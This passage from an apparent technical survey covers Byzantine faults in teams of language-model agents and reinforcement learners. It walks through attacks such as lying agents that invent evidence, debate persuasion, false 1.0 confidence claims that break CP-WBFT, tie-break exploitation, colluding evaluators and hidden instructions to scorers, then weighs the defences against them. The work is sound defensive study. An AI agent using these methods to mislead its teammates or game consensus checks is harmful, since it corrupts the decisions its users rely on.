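The damage was worse in a reading test, where the final agent couldn't see the story and each of the others saw only part of it. An honest team answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. One agent in the second layer that argued against the right answer, inventing evidence if necessary, lowered accuracy to 44.3%. This was the most severe case Wolf and colleagues found. When the six advisers could all read the whole story and Llama 3.1 70B was the final agent, one such agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%.

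Wolf and colleagues also removed the liar from the worst case, along with the part of the story it held. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the team would have done far better if that agent had crashed instead of lying. Lying is also the worse of the two faults in classical theory.

### Persuaded or outvoted

In a debate, agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues gave one of three debaters a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The majority answer after three rounds became the team's answer. If both honest agents start with the right answer, they will outvote the adversary unless it persuades at least one of them to change its answer.

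An adversary could often lower a team's accuracy. Teams of GPT-3.5 agents lost between 20 and 30 points of accuracy from the first round to the last on each of four tests, and they increasingly sided with the adversary. GPT-4o teams improved on two of the tests and lost at most 6 points on the others. They were more vulnerable when the adversary generated several arguments and used the most persuasive one, which turned a gain of 2.6 points on one test into a loss of 5.

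Longer debates didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back, even over nine rounds. Warning the honest agents about an adversary helped most models but not all.

More recent agents can be harder to persuade. *MADBench* (2026) describes debates in which three of five agents were compromised and gave the same wrong answer. The attack succeeded 28.3% of the time, but honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it in at most 3.26% of cases. The attackers therefore mostly outvoted the honest agents rather than persuading them, although *MADBench* notes that more carefully prepared evidence might persuade more of them.

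An agent can also mislead its team unintentionally, while remaining honest in the classical sense. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested three cooperative GLM-4.7-Flash agents on 114 ethics questions. Giving one agent a false fact lowered the team's accuracy by 15.8 points, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy by 32.5 points.

Debate can make a team's answers worse even when nobody has tampered with the team. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy can fall during a debate even if stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents often agree with a bad argument instead of challenging it. Batra (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with having agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. Debate gave slightly more accurate answers than the agents' initial majority vote, but it produced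 unanimous wrong answers more often than solitary reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, so a unanimous answer is weaker evidence after a debate than before one.

Mixing model families gives some protection. In every setting that *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports, adding an honest agent from another family to a debate with an adversary made correct answers less likely to turn into wrong ones. This fits the evidence that models from the same company share more of their errors.

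### Discarding the odd one out

A filter like W-MSR's sorts numbers and removes the extremes, but nobody can sort paragraphs this way. Wolf and colleagues instead converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their software divided the answers into two clusters, discarded the smaller one, and passed the rest to the final agent. In the reading test, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. When the final agent saw all the answers, labeled by cluster, accuracy was only 55%.

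This works only if honest answers resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker's. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tested attackers who gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind it. They measured the angle between each explanation's embedding and the centre of the honest group. The attacks typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, while a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians away. A cut-off strict enough to remove most of the attacks would also have removed many honest answers.

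A stricter answer format made the honest agents' explanations about twenty times more similar to each other but brought the attacks no closer to them, so the attacks were easier to spot. Designers may therefore gain more from restricting what agents can write than from using a better embedding.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues also found a flaw in their protocol. Suppose eight honest agents vote five to three that the evidence for a claim is insufficient. If two attackers vote with the three who think the evidence supports it, the vote is tied at five each. The protocol's tie-break rule favoured "support", so it certified the view of the honest minority. Because the rule was published, attackers could exploit it without persuading any honest agent to change its vote. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the flaw.

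### Trusting the most confident agent

Votes can also count for more when an agent is sure of its answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a method of this kind called CP-WBFT:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has a higher score than its own.
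3. The team takes the average score of the agents behind each answer and chooses the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Under the third rule, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 overrides six agents at 0.90, so a single well-informed agent can correct the whole team.

The simpler way to get the scores is to ask the agent how confident it is. The other way is to train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. On mathematics test questions, the best classifiers were correct about 85% of the time.

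Zheng and colleagues report that their method works when six of seven agents are Byzantine, and that language-model agents often tolerate a larger share of Byzantine members than the classical limit of one third. In a complete network, the version with classifiers raised average accuracy on ten maths questions from 14.3% to 100%.

The six "Byzantine" agents, however, were weaker models with the same helpful prompts as the honest one, not attackers. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In the test that asked agents for their confidence, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they exchanged anything. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right 65% of the time.

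In the version with classifiers, all six bad agents started with wrong answers, but none lied about its confidence, because the classifier read it directly from the model. Reading confidence this way requires access to every model's internals, which a designer won't have if outsiders run some of the agents.

### Why the one-third bound still stands

The classical bound concerns values that no member can check alone. A lieutenant, for example, has to rely on others to learn whether the commander ordered an attack. But one of the ten questions was what twelve concert tickets cost after a discount, which an agent can calculate without help. If every honest agent can solve the problem, they will all give the same correct answer without exchanging messages, however many liars the team contains.

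If agents can recognise the right answer but not find it, one honest agent must find it and get it to the others, who can check it and ignore everything else. This doesn't work if the answer is a private fact, such as a delivery date that a customer gave one agent by telephone, because the other agents have nothing to check it against. In that case, the number of liars matters again.

The experiment also had only one honest agent, and agreement becomes difficult only when there are at least two honest agents who could disagree. Even then, success against weak attackers would not refute the bound, as Anand and Pappas point out about their own results.

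### Letting others judge the answer

CP-WBFT is vulnerable if agents report their own confidence, because a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. Two other methods leave the judging to something other than the agent being judged.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present DecentLLMs, which separates the agents into workers and evaluators. It has no leader, so a series of bad leaders can't hold it up:

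1. The workers answer the question independently and send their answers to all the evaluators. A broadcast protocol prevents a worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

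On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that two voting systems with leaders would do so 64 and 50 times, but they assumed how good the leader's proposal would be and did not run the votes.

The method assumes that most evaluators are honest. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, it withstood six Byzantine evaluators but chose the Byzantine worker's answer when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. This can happen because, in a geometric median, every score pulls the result towards itself with equal strength. Colluders who give identical scores all pull towards the same point, while honest evaluators disagree, so their pulls partly cancel out. Eight honest evaluators can therefore pull less strongly than seven colluders.

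Honest evaluators can disagree widely. One correct answer received 19 points out of 100 from o4-mini and 100 from Qwen3-32B. Its combined score was 55.6, while a wrong answer scored 83.0. The Byzantine worker's answer was easier to judge because Jo and Park made such answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

Self-Anchored Consensus, by Lee and colleagues, has no separate evaluators. It adapts W-MSR to written answers:

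1. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer from 0 to 1 by solving the problem again and comparing the results.
2. It sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer in the same way. Among those that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers, with the scores it gave them, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

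The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls, because each agent scores all its neighbours in a single call.

### The retest

Lee and colleagues then tested both CP-WBFT and their own method against an agent that did lie about its confidence. For every question, this agent sent an answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents in a complete network, before and after they communicated.

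| Questions | Honest agents | Attackers | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on common sense | Four GPT-5, two GPT-4o | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 on mathematics | Four GPT-4o mini, two GPT-3.5 | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Six small Qwen3 models | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025, a maths competition | Four GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

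CP-WBFT had reportedly tolerated six bad agents out of seven, but it failed against one that lied about its confidence. The liar reported the maximum confidence, 1.0, so agents that were less than certain adopted its answer in the second step.

The comparison is less informative about Self-Anchored Consensus because Lee and colleagues tested only attackers that answer the wrong question, and such answers are easy to reject. Their agents never faced carefully argued wrong answers like those in the debates that Amayuelas and colleagues studied.

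### When the scorer is fooled

Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee for networks that are robust enough and in which each reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours. After filtering, a reliable agent keeps only answers that it scored at least as high as the reliable agents' answer it scored lowest. But the scores are the agent's own, so a high-scoring answer can still be false.

Suppose four agents use the method with F = 1. A reliable agent scores its own correct answer at 0.8 and the correct answers of two reliable neighbours at 0.6 and 0.7. The attacker sends a persuasive wrong answer, which the agent scores at 0.9. The filter discards the lowest-scoring of the three answers received, which is correct, and keeps the attacker's. The guarantee still holds, because both remaining scores are above 0.6. The agent then sees the attacker's answer at the top of its list, with an instruction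 to prefer answers with higher scores unless it believes its own is correct.

An agent that is sure of a wrong answer and gives its neighbours' correct answers low scores will also discard up to F of them. Lee and colleagues recognise this danger and say their method depends on how well the agents judge answers. Models that share a mistake are likely to give it high scores, and an attacker might hide instructions to the scorer in the text of its answer. Lee and colleagues tested neither problem.

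Whether agents should discuss their answers depends on how accurate they are alone. In a test with small open models on 500 maths problems, Self-Anchored Consensus raised accuracy from 42% to 55% for the weaker honest agents and from 68% to 72% for the stronger ones. In the HMMT test, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had every answer right before they exchanged messages. They outnumbered the three attackers, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time, but after six rounds of discussion the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems.

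## Which guarantees hold for policies that were learned?

Impossibility results apply to learned policies wherever their assumptions hold, but the guarantees of classical algorithms don't carry over. No protocol lets three participants tolerate one traitor without signatures, and that includes any protocol a neural network learns. Four participants can tolerate one traitor if they follow a suitable protocol, such as OM(1), but the proof for OM(1) doesn't cover four agents that do something else.

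### Every algorithm or one algorithm

Training can't overcome an impossibility result, but a learned policy may not meet the result's assumptions. The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem covers deterministic protocols, and a language model that samples its answers isn't deterministic. Vaidya and colleagues' network condition covers rules that use only the numbers an agent currently holds and receives, so it doesn't apply to an agent that remembers earlier rounds.

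Some conditions apply to only one algorithm. The eight-agent network on which W-MSR fails with F = 2 has enough links for Dolev's relaying protocol, so a policy that learned to relay messages might succeed there.

The guarantees hold only if enough agents follow the prescribed rule. If the designer prescribes W-MSR, ten agents that follow their own learned policies all count as faulty, unless their values match those W-MSR would produce. The designer could instead prescribe the learned policies. All ten agents would then count as honest, but the theorem about W-MSR would no longer apply.

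### What a designer can enforce

Ordinary software around the agents can enforce some of the classical assumptions, whatever the policies do:

| Assumption | Can outside software enforce it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Known members | Yes, if the designer starts every agent and issues every key | Agents from outside may share an owner |
| At most f faulty members | No | Different models and tighter permissions only make it more likely |
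| Reliable channels | Yes, by naming the sender and giving everyone the same message | The message may be false |
| Known delays | Partly, by treating late answers as missing | A slow honest agent counts towards f |
| Update rule | Yes for numbers and votes, no for free text | The policy may still supply a bad starting value |
| Validity | Partly, if a program can test the decision | A harmful decision may pass the test |

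Controlling the channels can also raise the number of traitors a team tolerates. If trusted software posts every message to a log that all the agents read, no agent can send different messages to different agents. With a suitable protocol, ten agents that exchange messages on time can then tolerate four traitors instead of three.

The limit f is different because it is a prediction that at most f agents will fail. Software can limit a team to ten agents, but it can't guarantee that at most three of them will rely on a false web page.

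### A filter around the policy

Filtering a model's inputs, as Anand and Pappas did, provides no guarantee by itself, because a model given the values 10, 12 and 13 can still output 50.

The software must therefore control the output too. Suppose agent i applies W-MSR's filter and keeps k values, including its own. Let lo and hi be the lowest and highest of these, and let y be the number the policy proposes. The software can *clip* y to the range of the retained values:

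c = min(hi, max(lo, y)).

If at most F of the agent's neighbours are faulty, the filter keeps lo and hi within the range of the honest agents' numbers, as in W-MSR, so c is also within that range, whatever the policy proposed.

Clipping restores safety, but it doesn't make the agents agree. In the earlier example, three honest agents hold 0, 4 and 8, and an attacker always sends 100. If each policy keeps proposing its agent's current number, every proposal is within the allowed range and the honest agents' numbers never change.

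W-MSR avoids this by giving each retained value a weight of at least α, a fixed positive number. LeBlanc and colleagues note that agents may fail to agree if the weights can shrink towards zero. A designer can impose the same minimum on a learned policy by mixing its clipped proposal with the retained values:

x_i[t+1] = α · (sum of the k retained values) + (1 − kα) · c, with kα ≤ 1.

Since c lies between lo and hi, it is a weighted average of those two values. The new number is therefore a weighted average of the retained values, with weights that add up to 1 and are each at least α. W-MSR's convergence theorem requires nothing more of the weights, which may change at every step. So if at most F agents are malicious and the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, the honest agents' numbers converge whatever their policies propose.

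Here is the first step for the three stubborn policies, with F = 1 and α = 0.1:

| Agent's value | Values retained | Policy proposes | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4, 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 4, 8 | 8 | 7.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 8 to 6.4, and it shrinks by another fifth at every further step. The policies still have some influence. The agent at 4, for example, could have moved to any value from 4.4 to 7.6, depending on what its policy proposed. A larger α reduces this influence, and α = 1/k removes it.

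Rounding can undo the guarantee. If the software rounded each new value to the nearest whole number, 4.4 would go back to 4 and 7.6 back to 8, and those two agents would never agree. The agents need to exchange decimals, but two nearly equal values may still round to different whole numbers at the end.

With this design, the participant is the policy together with the software around it. If an attacker hijacks the policy but the software is intact, the participant is still honest because the combination follows the rule. If the attacker also controls the software, the participant counts towards F. But if a hijacked policy supplies its agent's starting number, that number still counts as an honest input in the theorem, and the "honest range" widens to include it.

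### Learning by consensus

Agents can also use consensus while they are still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to favour those that bring more reward. Suppose each agent in a team observes only its own reward, but their shared goal is to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent can estimate that average and the long-run value of each situation. It updates the parameters of both estimates using its own reward, then averages them with its neighbours' parameters. Without attackers, the agents come to share estimates that reflect everyone's rewards.

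*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) shows that a single agent can take over this process. The attacker sends out its parameters but never averages in anyone else's, like the stubborn agent that always sends 100. The other agents' estimates provably converge to the attacker's, so the whole team learns to maximise the attacker's reward. In one simulation, five agents had to reach target squares on a grid. All five succeeded when none was an attacker, but when one was, only the attacker reached its target.

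Trimming the extreme values of each parameter does not fully protect agents from an attacker, because parameters that look reasonable one at a time can still combine into a bad estimate. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents and two situations, s = 0 and s = 1. The agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 when s = 0 and −3, −2 and −1 when s = 1, so the true average is 2 − 4s. They estimate it as a + bs, while an attacker always sends a = 5 and b = −10. Even with trimming, the honest agents' estimate for s = 0 rises above 3, the highest reward any of them receives there.

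Their alternative reduces each neighbour's parameters to a single number, an estimate of the error in that neighbour's latest prediction, and applies W-MSR's filter to these numbers. They prove that the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum under these assumptions:

- There are at most H Byzantine agents, and the network is (2H + 1)-robust.
- Every retained value has a minimum weight.
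- The estimates are linear, meaning that they are weighted sums of fixed features.
- The Byzantine agents' own policies eventually stop changing.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If all honest agents receive the same reward, false messages can't keep the estimates from reaching the right values.

More recent work recovers the exact result by assuming a weaker attacker. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) cite a 2024 result by Hairi and colleagues that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when some agents are Byzantine. Lee and Panagou instead assume that every agent follows the protocol and that attackers can change or block at most F messages per time step.

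In this method, each agent passes on its neighbours' parameters, so the others receive several copies. With F = 1, two agents can use each other's parameters if at least three separate routes of one or two steps connect them. Each accepts a version that arrives at least twice, and the attacker can't produce two matching false copies by changing one message. Pairs with fewer than three such routes must have none, because otherwise one agent might accept the other's parameters while its own aren't accepted, and some agents' rewards would count more than others in the average.

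The estimates then converge to the values they would reach without an attack. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, had earlier proved a similar result for agents that store a separate value for each combination of situation and action. That version requires 3F + 1 matching copies, and the traffic each agent sends can grow with the square of its number of neighbours.

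In a simulation where ten robots learned to form a circle, Lee and Panagou's newer method matched the reward of training without attacks, while two earlier filters did worse. The method's proof covers only linear estimates, but the robots used neural networks. The method also can't detect a hijacked agent that invents its own reward, because that agent sends the same false parameters along every route, so all the copies match.

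### Robust training and robust agents

Related methods protect the training of a single model on many machines. Each machine computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model's parameters, and a central machine combines these lists. If it simply averages them, a single bad gradient can ruin the result.

A trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter before averaging. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one machine's entire gradient. It measures the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the gradient with the smallest total. Suppose five machines send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 50 for a model with one parameter, and f is 1:

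| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest values | 1.175 |
| Plain average | 10.94 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.23 |
| Krum | 1.1 |

Both defences come close to the honest average, but neither equals it. Figura and colleagues point out that methods of this kind only limit how far the result can be from that average. Methods based on exact agreement about whole lists of numbers need far more machines, because the number of reliable ones must grow in proportion to the number of Byzantine machines times the number of parameters. That is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

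Robust training protects a model from bad gradients, but it doesn't prepare the model to handle compromised teammates after training. If a designer runs ten copies of the model as a team and one obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, the other nine may accept whatever the hijacked copy tells them. Krum can't prevent this because it operates only during training. The proof by Figura and colleagues also covers only attacks during training.

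Protecting a trained policy requires a method that runs while the agents work. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) trains a policy to act on a small random subset of the messages an agent receives. Once deployed, the agent runs the policy on many such subsets and combines the actions, for instance by a vote.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages, two of them false, and its policy reads two at a time, with each pair producing one vote for an action. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one false message. If an action gets 16 votes, at least one must come from a pair of honest messages. With three false messages, 21 pairs are contaminated, and the attackers could control a majority of the votes.

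This guarantee holds for any policy, because the vote takes place outside it. But it ensures only that the agent takes an action its policy would also have chosen from some honest messages. If the policy acts badly on honest messages, the vote may select a bad action. Each decision also takes 36 runs of the policy, which would require a lot of computation for a language-model agent.

### Trained attackers

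Designers can also train an attacker against their team, which is a harder test than an attacker that follows a fixed script. Figura and colleagues trained an attacker that knew the whole problem to lower the other agents' rewards. The team withstood the attack when its agents used the filter.

This is good evidence of resilience against that attacker, but the worst possible attack is at least as damaging as any that training finds, and may be much worse. The trained attacker shared the parameters of networks it had trained on a false objective. A Byzantine agent could choose every number in every message separately, and send different numbers to different neighbours. In Ju, Sun and colleagues' number game, agents with a filter agreed less often against a trained attacker than against one that sent extreme values, so testing only the cruder attacker would have overstated how well the filter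 worked.

Trying every attack is possible only in very small cases. If an attacker can send each of three honest agents any whole number from 0 to 50, it has 51³ = 132,651 choices in one round, and a computer could test them all. Over ten rounds it has 51³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁵¹. If the agents sample their answers, each sequence would also need many runs.

A real attacker may also have more time than the tester did. Once the team is deployed with fixed policies, someone with a copy of them can train attacks against it for months, and needs only one that works.
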